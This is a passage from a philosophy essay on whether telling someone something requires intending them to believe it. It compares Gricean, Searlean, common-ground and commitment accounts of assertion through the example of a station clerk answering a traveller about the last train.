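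Graham also doubts that all telling is assurance. Young children tell us where their toys are but rarely, if ever, take responsibility for our beliefs in the way Moran describes. The assurance view explains well why the clerk owes the traveller an answer he can vouch for. But it doesn't establish that his word would be a good reason for belief if she had no grounds for thinking him honest and competent.

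### Open lies and hidden influence

A liar can satisfy every condition in Grice's analysis. The lying clerk, who says "23:40" so that the traveller will miss the last train at 23:10, intends her to believe him, to recognise that he intends this, and to treat that recognition as a reason to believe him. He is happy for her to recognise these intentions too, so adding Strawson's clause or Schiffer's would not exclude him.

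The clerk also obeys Grice's prohibition on concealing which steps the speaker wants the hearer to use in her reasoning. The traveller relies on the thought that the clerk believes what he is telling her. That thought is false, but he wants her to rely on it and doesn't want to hide that he does. Grice doesn't require those steps to be true. The clerk hides his real belief about the train and his plan to strand her, but none of Grice's clauses requires him to reveal either.

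The assurance view doesn't exclude the liar either. Hinchman's full definition requires only that the speaker represent himself as intending to entitle the hearer to believe, and the lying clerk does this. But the view does offer an account of what is wrong with the lie. Hinchman mentions David Simpson's suggestion that a liar exploits the hearer's trust and so betrays her as well as deceiving her.

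A clerk could produce the same false belief without telling her anything, by leaving out an old timetable that shows a train at 23:40 and letting her find it on the counter. This works only if she doesn't discover what he is doing, because she would then wonder why he was going to such trouble. A clerk who lies needs her to know that he wants her to believe what he says. She can therefore ask him how he knows, or decide that she doesn't trust him, and she knows whom to blame if she misses her train. A traveller who finds the old timetable has no reason to ask whether she trusts the clerk, because she doesn't know that he is involved.

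Openness of this kind doesn't extend to a speaker's other motives. Suppose the last train really has gone, and the clerk says so hoping the traveller will take a room at his brother's hotel. He hides a motive she might like to know about, but he still tells her openly and truthfully that the train has gone. A rule requiring speakers to be open only about their communicative intentions would forbid planting the old timetable but would permit both his silence about the hotel and the other clerk's lie. To forbid the lie, we would need a further rule that speakers say only what they believe.

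## Answers given without trying to make the hearer believe them

The lying clerk, who wants the traveller to believe him, satisfies Grice's three clauses. But the clauses seem to exclude various speakers who mean what they say without trying to convince anyone of it. Grice himself listed six problem cases in *Utterer's Meaning and Intentions* (1969), which also contains the example of the smiling employee. Five of them conflict with clause 1, which requires the speaker to intend the hearer to believe what he says. These five therefore cast doubt on the premise that telling someone something means intending them to believe it.

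### The examinee

An examiner asks when the Battle of Waterloo took place, and a candidate answers "1815". He means that the battle took place in 1815, but he isn't trying to make the examiner believe it, since he assumes she already knows the date. Grice added that a candidate naturally thinks of the examiner's beliefs as independent of what candidates say. If she had the date wrong, she would mark him down rather than change her mind. Clause 1 therefore fails, and so do the other two, because both refer to an intention the candidate doesn't have.

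Grice suggested that the candidate might instead want the examiner to think that he thinks the battle took place in 1815, or want her to find out whether he knows the right answer. Grice thought the candidate might intend the first effect directly and the second indirectly. The examiner learns what the candidate thinks and compares it with what she knows.

The case matters here because the candidate is answering a question. The traveller asks the clerk about the train to find out about the train, but the examiner asks about Waterloo to find out about the candidate. It doesn't help Grice's premise to deny that the candidate tells her anything. It does sound a little odd to say that he told her when the battle took place, but he certainly answered her, so if he didn't tell her, answering isn't always telling. Nor does it help to say that he asserts the date without telling it to her, because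 the argument about answering systems would then need every assertion to aim at belief, and his doesn't aim at belief about Waterloo.

A candidate who recites the date of a battle hopes only to be correct and get the mark, but a doctoral candidate who defends a new account of the battle hopes to convince her examiners.

### Confessions, reminders and conclusions

In Grice's second case, a mother tells her child that it's no good denying that he broke the window, and the child says, "Yes, I did." She already believes it, and he knows that she does, so clause 1 fails again. She wants him to say it. Grice suggested that the child intends her to think he is willing to say so, or at least that he is no longer willing to pretend otherwise. The first suggestion is risky because, as Neale explains, Grice hoped to define saying in terms of what speakers mean. He can't also explain what the child means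 in terms of saying.

Reminders fail clause 1 for a similar reason. A man can't recall a woman's name, and his friend says "Rose" or, in Grice's version, holds up a rose. The man believed all along that her name was Rose, and the friend only wants to bring it back to mind. The reminder also fails clause 3 because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, seeing the rose may be enough to prompt his memory, whether or not he considers what his friend intended.

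People sometimes go over facts they all remember. Two colleagues choosing a supplier might tell each other that the contract ends in May and that the budget is nearly spent, though neither needs convincing. Grice thought the aim of such a review was for the hearer, and perhaps the speaker, to have the facts in mind at once.

To cover reminders and reviews, Grice considered changing the intended effect from a belief to an activated belief, one that the person both holds and has in mind. Someone can lack an activated belief because he doesn't believe the thing or because he isn't thinking of it. Informing would address the first lack and reminding the second, but both would aim at an activated belief. This change solves the problem with clause 1 but not the one with clause 3, since the rose can still remind the hearer without his relying on the friend's intention.

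The conclusion of an argument is the one case on the list that satisfies clause 1. Suppose the clerk tells the traveller that trains leave every forty minutes from 21:00 and that none leaves after midnight, so the last one leaves at 23:40. He wants her to believe the conclusion, but he expects her to believe it because of the premises, not because she sees that he wants her to, so clause 3 fails. John Searle made a similar complaint about books, that only an egocentric author intends readers to believe something because he has said so. Neither example weakens the argument about answering systems, which depends only on clause 1.

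In the last case, Grice imagines a man who thinks the speaker is almost always wrong about certain things, or who can't bear to agree with him. Knowing this, the speaker says, "My mother thinks very highly of you", so that the man will conclude that she has a low opinion of him. Even so, Grice was somewhat inclined to say that the speaker meant that his mother thinks well of the man.

### Letting the hearer know what one thinks

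Grice's main response was to require that the speaker intend the hearer to think that the speaker believes what he says. The speaker need not also intend the hearer to believe it. So the clerk means that the last train leaves at 23:40 if he intends the traveller to think, partly by recognising this intention, that the clerk believes it does.

Grice (1968) named the two possibilities in *Utterer's Meaning, Sentence-Meaning, and Word-Meaning*, a companion article from the same Harvard lectures, published a year earlier. He asked readers to assume that his basic account was roughly right so that he could use it to explain other kinds of meaning. As Neale reports, he called an utterance exhibitive if the speaker intends the hearer to believe that the speaker has a certain attitude, such as a belief or an intention. He called it protreptic if the speaker also intends the hearer to acquire a corresponding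 attitude as a result. The candidate's "1815" is merely exhibitive. The clerk's "23:40" is protreptic, because he wants the traveller to believe it and expects her to do so on learning that he does. If a trainee clerk recited "23:40" to show his supervisor that he had learnt the timetable, his utterance would be merely exhibitive.

The revision deals well with three of the six cases. It fits the examinee, for whom Grice seems to have designed it. It fits the clerk who argues for 23:40, since he wants the traveller to see that he accepts the conclusion but relies on the premises to convince her. It also fits the countersuggestible man, who disagrees with a remark only if he thinks the speaker believes it.

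The confession is harder to explain, because the mother presumably assumes that her child remembers breaking the window, so his "Yes, I did" can't be meant to inform her that he believes it. Reminders are harder still, and Neale gives an example in which the speaker doesn't even share the belief. A host has invited a guest for half past seven, and a friend has told the host that he doubts the guest will come. At seven the friend sees that the host has lost track of time while they were talking, and says, "He'll be here in half an hour." The friend can't expect the host to think he has changed his mind. He wants to remind the host of the host's own belief that the guest is coming. Neale suggests that the first clause may have to offer alternatives, a belief about the speaker in some cases and an activated belief about the guest in others. That would fit the examples better, but it wouldn't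 explain why either effect is enough for meaning something.

John McDowell raised a different objection, that the revision misrepresents what communication is mainly for. The traveller asked about the train and isn't particularly interested in the clerk's state of mind. Grice can reply that the clerk intends her to learn about the train by learning what he thinks, much as she does if she treats his intention as evidence. But this reply makes the trainee's act the basic one and treats informing someone, as the clerk does, as a special case of it with a further purpose.

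Some liars don't fit the revised account either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the double bluff, in which a speaker tells the truth to a hearer who he expects will suspect a lie. Suppose the traveller has caught the clerk lying before, and the clerk wants to strand her. He says "23:40", which is true, hoping she will think he believes something else and go to the platform at the wrong time. He doesn't intend her to believe that the train leaves at 23:40, or that he thinks it does. Unlike the man who talks about his mother, the clerk needs his hearer to be wrong about what he believes.

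### Speakers who don't care and speakers who can't hope

So far every speaker has wanted to affect the hearer's beliefs in some way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a station employee who reads a list of departures over the loudspeaker, including the four o'clock train to London. He may not care whether any passenger believes him, because he is only doing his job, yet he still seems to communicate that the train leaves at four. Searle made the same point about people who speak from a sense of duty. The revision doesn't help, because an announcer who doesn't care whether passengers believe the time will hardly care whether they know his own opinion of it.

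But someone can intend a result without caring about it. The announcer may intend passengers to learn the departure time only because his employers pay him to inform them. One test is what he would do if he found out that nobody believed the loudspeaker any more after a week of wrong announcements. If he would repeat himself or send someone to the platform, he was probably trying to inform people. If he would just read out the next line, it's hard to see what makes belief his aim. Some announcers would surely just read on, and passengers can learn the time from them just as well.

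Stephen Schiffer replied that speakers in such cases mean something only in an extended sense, which depends on the primary sense Grice analysed. On this view, the announcer's words mean that the train leaves at four because people usually use them to get others to believe it. William Alston doubted that all the counterexamples could be treated this way, and that trying to do so was a good method. A passenger who misses her train because of a wrong announcement has the same complaint whether the announcer was conscientious or bored. It is therefore hard to find anything secondary about what the bored announcer told her, apart from its failure to fit Grice's analysis.

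Schiffer's reply may still be right about where the words get their meaning. In a passage that Neale quotes, Grice says that a word's meaning depends on the intentions it is generally best for speakers to have in using it, but that they need not always have them. If statements are connected with belief only in this way, then producing belief is the aim of the general practice of making statements, and a particular announcer may not share it.

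Other speakers would like their hearers to believe them but know they have no chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is stonewalling, which is repeating an assertion without any hope of convincing the hearer. Suppose a spokesman tells a reporter for the fifth time that the minister never saw the memo, although the reporter has a copy with the minister's notes on it. If nobody can intend an effect they think they have no hope of producing, the spokesman can't intend the reporter to believe him, or to think that he believes it himself. Sometimes he has another audience, such as the newspaper's readers, who might still be persuaded. But he could say the same thing in a private call that neither of them will ever mention again, where he has no other audience.

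In a bald-faced lie, both sides know that the claim is false, and each knows that the other knows. In Thomas Carson's example, a student caught cheating tells the dean that he didn't cheat. The student knows that the dean knows he did, but also that the dean never punishes anyone who doesn't confess. Carson and Roy Sorensen count such statements as lies, although the speaker doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If they are right, and if lying involves asserting something, the student asserts that he didn't cheat without intending the dean to believe it or to think that the student believes it.

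A follower of Grice could deny that the student asserts anything. Some utterances count as moves in a procedure whatever the speaker intends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poker player who says "check" when he meant to bet, and who has still checked. Perhaps the student's denial is a move of this kind, like a plea of "not guilty" in court, and matters only because of the dean's rule about confessions. But the dean could reasonably call the student a liar, and we don't usually say that of a guilty defendant who pleads not guilty. The dean could also ask the student where he got the answers, and "I was only entering a plea" would be a poor reply. These reactions suggest that the student did assert something, but they don't prove it, because people may use "lie" loosely for any brazen falsehood.

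Neale would weaken the first clause so that the speaker need only intend the hearer actively to entertain the thought he expresses. Speakers often want their hearers to believe it too, but this wish would no longer be part of meaning something. Neale proposed the change in response to the examinee, the reminders and Searle's dutiful speaker, but it seems to cover the spokesman and the student as well, since each can make his hearer think about a claim that the hearer rejects. It also covers suppositions. If the clerk says, "Suppose the last train left at 23:40", he wants the traveller to entertain the thought that it did, but he hasn't told her so. Neale was analysing speaker meaning, which perhaps ought to include suppositions. A definition of telling would have to distinguish it from supposing, and Grice had used intended belief to do that.

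### Notices, diaries and empty rooms

These speakers all have a hearer, but people also seem to mean something when they write diaries or practise speeches in empty rooms. In his 1969 article, Grice dealt with these cases by sorting them according to what the speaker thinks about a possible audience.

Someone who puts up a notice saying "This bridge is dangerous" thinks that somebody may read it. A diarist may expect to read her own entries in ten years' time. A man rehearsing a speech knows that nobody is listening but imagines an audience. Someone who scribbles notes to clear her head may have no audience in mind, real or imaginary. Grice proposed, roughly, that in all these cases the speaker intends the utterance to be such that a certain kind of person would respond to it in the intended way if they came across it. The kind can be as narrow as the diarist's future self or as wide as anyone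 who reads English.

This works well for notices. The person who put up the sign doesn't know who will cross the bridge, but he wants whoever does to believe that it is dangerous. The railway staff who feed the departure board could have a similar intention about whoever reads it, even if they have never heard of the traveller. That intention would make the display an assertion. It is less clear whether the display would also be a telling, since telling requires a particular hearer.

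The proposal is much less convincing for private notes. A woman might write that she no longer loves her husband and then burn the page. She would be horrified if anyone read it, so it's odd to credit her with an intention about how a reader would respond. She chose words that would have told an English reader what she felt, because of what those words mean in English. But Grice wanted to explain the meanings of words by the intentions of the people who use them. If all she intended was to use words with the right meaning, her intention can't be part of that explanation.

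### Answering with no belief to show

The revised account fits Grice's examinee because an oral examiner is interested in what the examinee thinks. It fits less well if he marks "1815" on a sheet that a scanner compares with a list of correct answers and that nobody reads. He could still have Grice's hypothetical reader in mind, but he is more likely to be thinking only about which answer is correct.

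Or suppose the examinee has told the examiner his eccentric theory that the battle took place in 1816, and then answers "1815" because he knows she wants that answer. He can't expect her to think he believes it. It seems fair to describe him as only reporting the accepted date, so that his full answer would be "According to the textbooks, 1815", but the examiner can mark his answer correct without deciding whether to accept that description. Jennifer Lackey's case of a teacher who tells her class something well supported that she doesn't believe raises a similar problem outside examinations.

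Other accounts keep the link with the speaker's belief but drop the intention about the hearer, at least in part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Williams held that a sincere assertion is a direct expression of belief, and that only an insincere speaker has to intend the hearer to think he has the belief. This fits the ordinary candidate, who says what he thinks and needs no intention about what the examiner will think, but not the stonewalling spokesman, who is insincere and has no hope that anyone will think he believes what he says. Max Black and Donald Davidson proposed instead that a speaker who asserts something represents himself as believing it. The spokesman and the cheating student can both do that without fooling anyone. The proposal would also explain why it is strange to say, "The last train leaves at 23:40, but I don't believe it does", although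 both halves could be true. However, it is hard to specify what "represents" means. The clerk doesn't state that he has a belief about the train, but he does more than an actor who speaks the same line on stage.

On all of these accounts, an answerer without beliefs, such as the departure board, has nothing to express sincerely. It might still represent itself as having a belief, as a waxwork can look tired, but Black and Davidson didn't mean that. The board also has no intentions. Something with intentions but no beliefs, if that is possible, could satisfy Grice's revised clause only by trying to make the asker think it had a belief that it lacked.

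The traveller can still learn the time from the board without supposing that it believes anything about her train. She relies on the railway to keep the display in line with the timetable, so if she doubts the "23:40", she will wonder whether someone has updated it. If she doubts the clerk, she can also wonder whether he believes what he says. If a machine without beliefs displayed "I'm quite sure it's 23:40", it would encourage her to reason about the machine as she does about the clerk, and to feel reassured by a conviction that nobody holds.

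## Aiming to be understood or accepted instead of believed

The spokesman who denies for the fifth time that the minister saw the memo has no hope of convincing the reporter, but he wants the reporter to recognise his words as a denial. To handle cases like his, Grice's analysis could keep the idea that speakers aim at an effect in the hearer but replace belief with another effect. John Searle replaced it with understanding. Robert Stalnaker's model of conversation suggests that the hearer need only accept what the speaker says for the purposes of the conversation.

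### Searle's analysis

Searle objected in *Speech Acts* (1969) that Grice had made a perlocutionary effect, such as convincing someone, part of meaning something. A hearer can recognise that a speaker wants her to believe something and still refuse to believe it. Grice required only that the speaker try to convince her, but Searle denied that even this was necessary. The spokesman seems to be an example of a speaker who means what he says without trying to convince anyone.

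For Searle, the effect that belongs to an act such as asserting "consists simply in the hearer understanding the utterance of the speaker". Bach and Harnish, in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts*, a book of 1979 that builds on Grice, quote this remark and agree with it, though they reject much else in Searle's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the analysis that Searle based on the idea. A speaker who utters a sentence and means it literally intends:

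1. that the utterance make the hearer aware that certain conditions hold, which the rules of the language attach to the sentence;
2. that it do so by means of the hearer's recognising intention 1;
3. that the hearer recognise intention 1 through her knowledge of those rules.

For an assertion, the condition is that the utterance counts as an undertaking that things are as the speaker says. So a clerk who says "The last train leaves at 23:40" intends the traveller to realise that he has vouched for the time, but he needn't intend her to believe that the train leaves then. Searle's account still involves belief, because a traveller who knows that the clerk has vouched for the time also believes that he has. But she could believe this about the clerk even if she thought he was lying about the train.

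The third clause deals with cases like Searle's example of an American soldier captured by Italian troops. The soldier wants them to believe that he is a German officer, but the only German he knows is a line of poetry about lemon trees. He recites it, hoping they will think he is telling them in German who he is. He arguably satisfies Grice's clauses, but he doesn't mean by the line that he is a German officer. Searle's clause excludes him because his plan would fail if his captors knew the rules of German. It also excludes the flashing headlights and the drawing that Grice wanted to cover, but this matters less for answers, which are mostly in words.

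### How recognising an intention can fulfil it

Bach and Harnish hold that communicative intentions differ from other intentions in that the hearer's recognising them is all it takes to fulfil them. A prisoner may fail to escape even if a guard recognises that he intends to. Likewise, the traveller may recognise that the clerk wants to convince her and still doubt him. But if the clerk intends only that she recognise what he is telling her, he succeeds as soon as she recognises it.

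This can sound circular, as if the traveller's recognition had to produce itself. Bach and Harnish reply that it doesn't, and that it would be a miracle if it did. The traveller assumes that the clerk has some intention he wants her to identify, and she works out what it is from his words and the situation. On their account, she reasons roughly as follows:

1. He is uttering "23:40".
2. He means a time of day by it.
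3. He is saying that the last train leaves at that time.
4. If he is speaking literally, he is claiming that it does, in answer to my question.

To reach step 3, the traveller relies on her and the clerk both knowing that she has just asked about the last train. To reach step 4, she also relies on what Bach and Harnish call the communicative presumption, the shared belief that people who say something to someone are trying to perform some recognisable act, such as asserting or asking. Because of this presumption, the clerk doesn't have to show that he is communicating, whereas someone who frowns deliberately has to. If he were only rehearsing a line, he would have to show that he wasn't communicating. The traveller can take all four steps without believing what he says about the train.

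The proposal that a speaker aims to be understood fits the spokesman. It also fits an example that Green's *Assertion and Convention* takes from the philosopher Frank Vlach. Joan of Arc says to her accusers, "God tells me what to do", although she knows they are too prejudiced to believe her. The bored station announcer is harder to explain this way. If he would keep reading through a loudspeaker he knew was broken, he isn't trying to make anyone understand him either. Green adds the case of a man who says unkind things to a portrait of his late uncle, who was rich and left him only the portrait.

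Green therefore drops the requirement that speakers intend to affect other people. He requires only that they act overtly, meaning that they act intentionally and intend to make that plain to anyone who looks. He compares this to jaywalking so flagrantly that nobody could think the person had wandered into the road by accident.

A bigger problem with defining telling by the aim of being understood is that people who ask, order or warn also want their hearers to understand them, so this aim doesn't distinguish telling from other acts. The definition must also say what the traveller has to understand the clerk to be doing. If telling is trying to produce belief, she must understand that he is trying to produce belief, and the definition depends on Grice's first clause again. Searle avoids this by defining assertion through the speaker's undertaking, but Bach and Harnish bring the hearer's belief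 back into the definition.

### Expressing an intention that the hearer believe

On Bach and Harnish's definition, a speaker asserts that *p* if he expresses:

1. the belief that *p*;
2. the intention that the hearer believe that *p*.

"Express" has a technical sense here. A speaker expresses an attitude if he intends the hearer to take his utterance as a reason to think he has the attitude, and to do so partly by recognising this intention. He doesn't need to have the attitude. The lying clerk expresses a belief he lacks, and a speaker could express an intention to convince someone without having that intention.

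The traveller understands the clerk if she recognises that he is offering his "23:40" as a reason to think that he believes it and wants her to believe it. Bach and Harnish count any further effect on her as perlocutionary, including the conclusion that he really has these attitudes.

Even so, the second clause mentions the hearer's belief, and Bach and Harnish use similar clauses throughout their classification of statements. They define answering as expressing a belief about something the hearer has asked and the intention that she share it. They list "tell" alongside "inform", where the speaker expresses the intention that the hearer form the belief, not just have it. Their definition of guessing covers a clerk who replies "23:40, at a guess" and so expresses the intention that the traveller believe there is some reason, but not enough, to think the train leaves then. They add that speakers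 generally do have the intentions they express.

The exam candidate fits this classification fairly well. He can express the intention that the examiner believe the battle took place in 1815, but hardly the intention that she form this belief, since she already has it. So he answers her without telling her anything. For speakers who know that the hearer won't change her mind, Bach and Harnish replace the intention with a wish that she believed them. This fits the spokesman, who presumably wishes the reporter believed him.

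The student who denies cheating to a dean who knows he cheated is harder to fit into this account. To express the belief that he didn't cheat, the student must intend the dean to take his denial as a reason to think he holds that belief. Someone can offer a reason knowing that stronger evidence will outweigh it, but the student doesn't seem to be offering the dean any evidence of his beliefs.

If Bach and Harnish are right, the premise that telling someone something means intending her to believe it is too strong. The speaker only has to give her a reason to think that he intends this. The argument about answering systems would then show only that whatever answers a question presents itself as wanting the asker to believe the answer. Even this conclusion applies only to answerers with intentions, because expressing an attitude in this sense requires an intention.

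### Adding an answer to the common ground

Stalnaker starts from what the people in a conversation take for granted together. According to Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, a proposition is common ground in a group if:

1. everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation;
2. everyone believes that everyone accepts it;
3. everyone believes that everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on.

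He represents the common ground as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. This set, called the context set, contains every world in which all of the common ground is true, so it shrinks as people take more for granted.

Suppose a poster in the station lists the last train's departure time as 23:00, 23:20 or 23:40, depending on the day. The clerk and the traveller both take this for granted, so the context set contains three kinds of worlds, one for each time. When the clerk answers "23:40", he proposes to remove the worlds in which the train leaves at 23:00 or 23:20. If the traveller accepts his answer, the new context set is the overlap between the old one and the set of worlds in which the answer is true, so it contains only worlds in which the train leaves at 23:40.

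If she objects that the departure board shows 23:20, all three times stay open, but it still becomes common ground that the clerk has said "23:40". Stalnaker compares an utterance to a power cut that two people experience in the same room. Both can see what has happened, and each can see that the other has seen it. He notes that even the most closed-minded hearer comes to believe that the speaker has said something.

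In an earlier paper, Stalnaker proposed three rules for assertions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The example shows what each one requires.

- *What the speaker asserts should be true in some worlds in the context set but not in all of them.* "Before midnight" would remove none of the three times, and "00:15" would remove them all.
- *It should be either true or false in every world in the context set.* If a strike might have stopped all the trains, there are worlds with no last train. On some views, "The last train leaves at 23:40" is neither true nor false in those worlds, so the traveller can't tell whether to remove them.
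- *The utterance should express the same proposition in every world in the context set.* If the clerk says "That one" and points to a line on a screen that the traveller can't see, what he has said depends on which line it is. She doesn't know which times to remove.

The model works well for the child's confession. He and his mother both believe that he broke the window, but they couldn't take it for granted together while he was denying it. His "Yes, I did" lets them, though it doesn't change what she believes about the window. The model works less well for the colleagues who remind each other that the contract ends in May. If they already take this for granted, saying it again removes nothing and breaks the first rule.

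An assertion is only a proposal to change the common ground. Just as a politician can propose a motion he knows will fail, the spokesman can propose that he and the reporter take it for granted that the minister never saw the memo, even though he knows the reporter will refuse.

### Accepting an answer without believing it

To accept a proposition, in Stalnaker's sense, is to treat it as true for some reason. The simplest reason is that we believe it, but we may also presume that a defendant is innocent in order to be fair, or assume that a bridge will flood in order to plan for it.

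In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows the man's glass contains Perrier, but the drink doesn't matter, so he doesn't correct her. They carry on as if the man were drinking a martini. Alice may even know it is Perrier and use the description because she thinks Bob believes it is a martini.

The example shows that people can accept things they don't believe, but it doesn't show that telling aims only at acceptance. Bob accepts the background assumption about the drink without believing it. But Alice tells him that the man is a philosopher, and Stalnaker thinks she intends him to believe that. In Stalnaker's view, the pretence about the martini is reasonable when it is an efficient way to communicate something true.

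The cheating student is a better example of someone who aims only at acceptance. He knows the dean won't believe his denial, but he may hope the dean will treat it as true for the purposes of the hearing.

Common ground also depends on beliefs about the conversation. If it is common ground that the train leaves at 23:40, the clerk and the traveller need only accept that it does, but each must believe that the other accepts it. Stalnaker insists that this information must really be available to them, and points out that even a liar relies on the hearer having the information she needs to interpret his lies. So a speaker who wants his answer to become common ground does aim at some of the hearer's beliefs, namely those about what the two of them accept.

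### Suppositions and guesses

Assumptions and conjectures can change the common ground just as assertions do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If the clerk says, "Suppose it leaves at 23:40; then you have time for dinner", and the traveller goes along with this, she removes 23:00 and 23:20 just as she would if he had asserted the time. So removing them can't be what makes his plain "23:40" an assertion.

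Harris and colleagues observe that this generality lets theorists discuss how speech acts change the context even if they disagree about what speech acts are. But it also leaves their disagreement about assertion unresolved. According to the Encyclopedia, Stalnaker hasn't tried to add what is distinctive of assertion to the model, but Jonathan Schaffer, Max Kölbel and Andreas Stokke have.

Distinguishing assertions from suppositions by how long they last seems to work only if the distinction depends on what the hearer believes afterwards. Stalnaker notes that an assumption may become common ground only temporarily. But the clerk and the traveller could suppose for their whole conversation that the train leaves at 23:40, and an assertion would last no longer as common ground. Once the traveller walks away, she normally believes that the train leaves at 23:40 if the clerk asserted it, but if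 they only supposed it, she still doesn't know when to be on the platform.

Green distinguishes these acts by what the speaker is answerable for. If the train leaves at 23:20, a clerk who asserted or conjectured that it leaves at 23:40 was wrong, but a clerk who only said "suppose" was not. If the traveller asks for reasons, the clerk who asserted it should have strong justification and the one who conjectured it should have some, but a clerk who made a sheer guess needn't have any. This separates assertion from the other acts without mentioning the hearer's belief. However, the distinction now depends on the speaker's commitments, no longer on how the common ground changes.

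The philosopher Peter Pagin, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, distinguishes assertion partly by how hearers normally respond. He defines an assertion as an utterance that is prima facie informative. By default, the speaker makes it partly because it is true, and the hearer responds by becoming more confident of it, to a level above one half. These are only defaults, since speakers can lie and hearers can be suspicious. Suppositions don't normally work like this, because the traveller can go along with one without becoming more confident that it is true. Pagin's account therefore doesn't require Grice's intention to produce belief, but it still includes something close to belief as the hearer's normal response.

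### Whether an answer has a point if nobody believes it

If travellers at a station understood every answer they got but never believed any of them, they would soon stop asking. Accepting the answers at the ticket window wouldn't help much either if they left with the same opinions they had when they arrived. A traveller needs to be on the platform at the right time, so she needs something she can rely on after the conversation ends.

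Some sincere questions seem to ask only for something to understand or accept, but the answer is still useless if the asker doesn't believe it. A reporter who asks for the minister's position may only want to understand it well enough to print it. The reporter must still believe that this is the minister's position, even without believing that the minister is right. Similarly, a planner who asks a colleague, "What time shall we assume for the last train?" wants a time that they can both accept, and has to believe that the answer is the time they have settled on, whether or not the train actually leaves then.

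Defenders of understanding or acceptance can reply that the point of an act need not be part of its definition. People usually lock a door to keep others out, but a locksmith who locks it to test the key has still locked it. Similarly, they can say, people answer questions because hearers often believe them, but the clerk has answered once he has made a claim that he intends the traveller to understand, or has proposed that they take it for granted. Bach and Harnish hold that people generally speak mainly to achieve some further effect on the hearer, even though the act doesn't require that effect. Stalnaker likewise thinks that when people are simply exchanging information, they speak so that others will learn something new.

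This reply explains how the bored announcer or the hopeless spokesman can make a statement without trying to convince anybody. But we may be unable to explain some practices without mentioning their purpose. We could hardly explain what a lock is without saying that locks keep people out, although a particular lock may hang on an open gate. If telling is like this, we have to mention the hearer's belief to explain the practice, but the clerk can still tell the traveller the time without trying to make her believe it.

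## Assertion as taking on a commitment

If the traveller misses her train because the clerk told her "23:40", she can hold him responsible, whatever he hoped to achieve by answering. Some philosophers define assertion by this responsibility. On their accounts, a speaker who asserts something commits himself to it, whether or not he is trying to convince anyone. The spokesman who keeps denying that the minister saw the memo has no hope of convincing the reporter, but if a newspaper prints the memo, he will have to answer for his denials. The student who tells the dean that he didn't cheat is also committed to what he says.

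### Liability for being wrong

Peirce held that anyone who asserts something becomes "liable to the penalties of the social law", or at least of the moral law, if it is false, unless he has a good excuse. William Alston made the idea more precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a speaker takes responsibility for a proposition if he knowingly opens himself to blame should it be false. The Encyclopedia compares this to signing a contract. By answering "23:40", the clerk gives the traveller a right to reproach him if the last train leaves earlier. She may lose that right if he has an excuse, such as that the railway changed the timetable a minute ago without telling him.

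Alston explained this liability by holding that the speaker subjects his utterance to a rule that permits it only if the proposition is true (Cull 2019, *When Alston Met Brandom*). The speaker must do this himself; it isn't enough that his community has such a rule. So Alston's account requires the speaker to subject his utterance to the rule, but not to have any intention about what the hearer will believe.

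Taking responsibility for a proposition isn't enough to assert it. When a major orders a private to polish her boots, he takes responsibility for her having boots, but he doesn't assert that she has any. Alston therefore added that the speaker's sentence must explicitly present the proposition. Roughly, each part of the proposition must correspond to a part of the sentence, and the parts must fit together in the same way. "The last train leaves at 23:40" passes this test, but the clerk's bare "23:40" doesn't, because it has no words for the train or for leaving.

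Alston treated such fragments as shortened sentences. Cull objects that "Joanna batted well today" could then be short for "Joanna batted well and played cricket today", and the speaker would be asserting that Joanna played cricket, when the speaker only presupposes it. Cull proposes instead that the clerk's fragment, like "yes", refers back to a sentence that the traveller's question supplies.

Searle's account also rests on a rule, under which an assertion counts as an undertaking that things are as the speaker says. He called the rule constitutive because it defines what asserting is, just as a rule of chess defines checkmate. His other rules set the conditions for an assertion to be free of defects. The speaker should have evidence for what he says and should believe it, and it shouldn't be obvious to both parties that the hearer already knows it. The exam candidate who gives the date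 of Waterloo seems to break the last of these rules, but he still asserts the date. Searle also thought speakers imply that they meet these conditions. The Encyclopedia notes the odd consequence that anyone who asserts something implies that it isn't obviously true.

These commitments resemble promises. Gary Watson distinguishes the two by what the speaker is primarily committed to. Someone who promises to hold the train is committed to making that happen, but someone who says when it leaves is committed to a claim whose defensibility doesn't depend on what he does next. Katherine Hawley treats every assertion as a promise to speak truthfully. Her view has trouble with hedging, because "Maybe I'll hold the train" is a good assertion, while "I promise that maybe I'll hold the train" isn't really a promise.

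### A duty to defend the claim or withdraw it

On Robert Brandom's account, asserting a claim commits the speaker to defending it against legitimate challenges and authorises the hearer to claim anything that follows from it. In John MacFarlane's version, a speaker who is appropriately challenged must give adequate grounds, refer the challenge to a person whose word he was relying on, or withdraw the assertion.

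A speaker can fulfil this duty and still be wrong. Suppose the traveller challenges the clerk's claim, and he shows her tonight's official timetable, which contains a misprint. He has defended his claim well enough, but it was false, so if she blames him, he needs the misprint as an excuse.

Brandom thinks of a conversation as having a score, a running record of who is committed and entitled to what. The record for the clerk and the traveller might look like this:

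| Stage | What the clerk has vouched for | What he owes | What the traveller may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before he answers | Nothing about the last train | Nothing | Ask him |
| After "23:40" | That the last train leaves at 23:40, and whatever follows from this | Grounds, if someone appropriately challenges him | Repeat the time on his authority, draw conclusions from it, and refer doubters to him |
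| After "How do you know?" | The same | Grounds, the name of the person he is relying on, or a retraction | Insist on one of these before using the claim |
| After "Sorry, I take that back" | Nothing about the last train | No defence of 23:40 | No longer cite him, but complain if she has already acted on the claim |

None of these entries records what the traveller believes about the train. If she thinks the clerk is lying, she probably won't repeat the time on his authority, but she is still entitled to, and he must still give her his grounds if she asks.

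The clerk is committed to more than he says. He can't tell the next customer that the last train leaves at 23:10 without contradicting himself, and it would be strange for him to run for the 23:10 as his last chance to get home. But as Green points out, speakers don't assert everything that follows from what they assert. They are also less committed to a conclusion that rests partly on a conjecture. If the clerk asserts the time of the train but only conjectures that the buffet stays open until the last train goes, he is committed only to the conjecture that the buffet is open at 23:30.

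Once the clerk withdraws the claim, he no longer has to defend it, but he still seems liable for what has already happened. If the traveller sent her taxi away because of his answer, she can still blame him for that.

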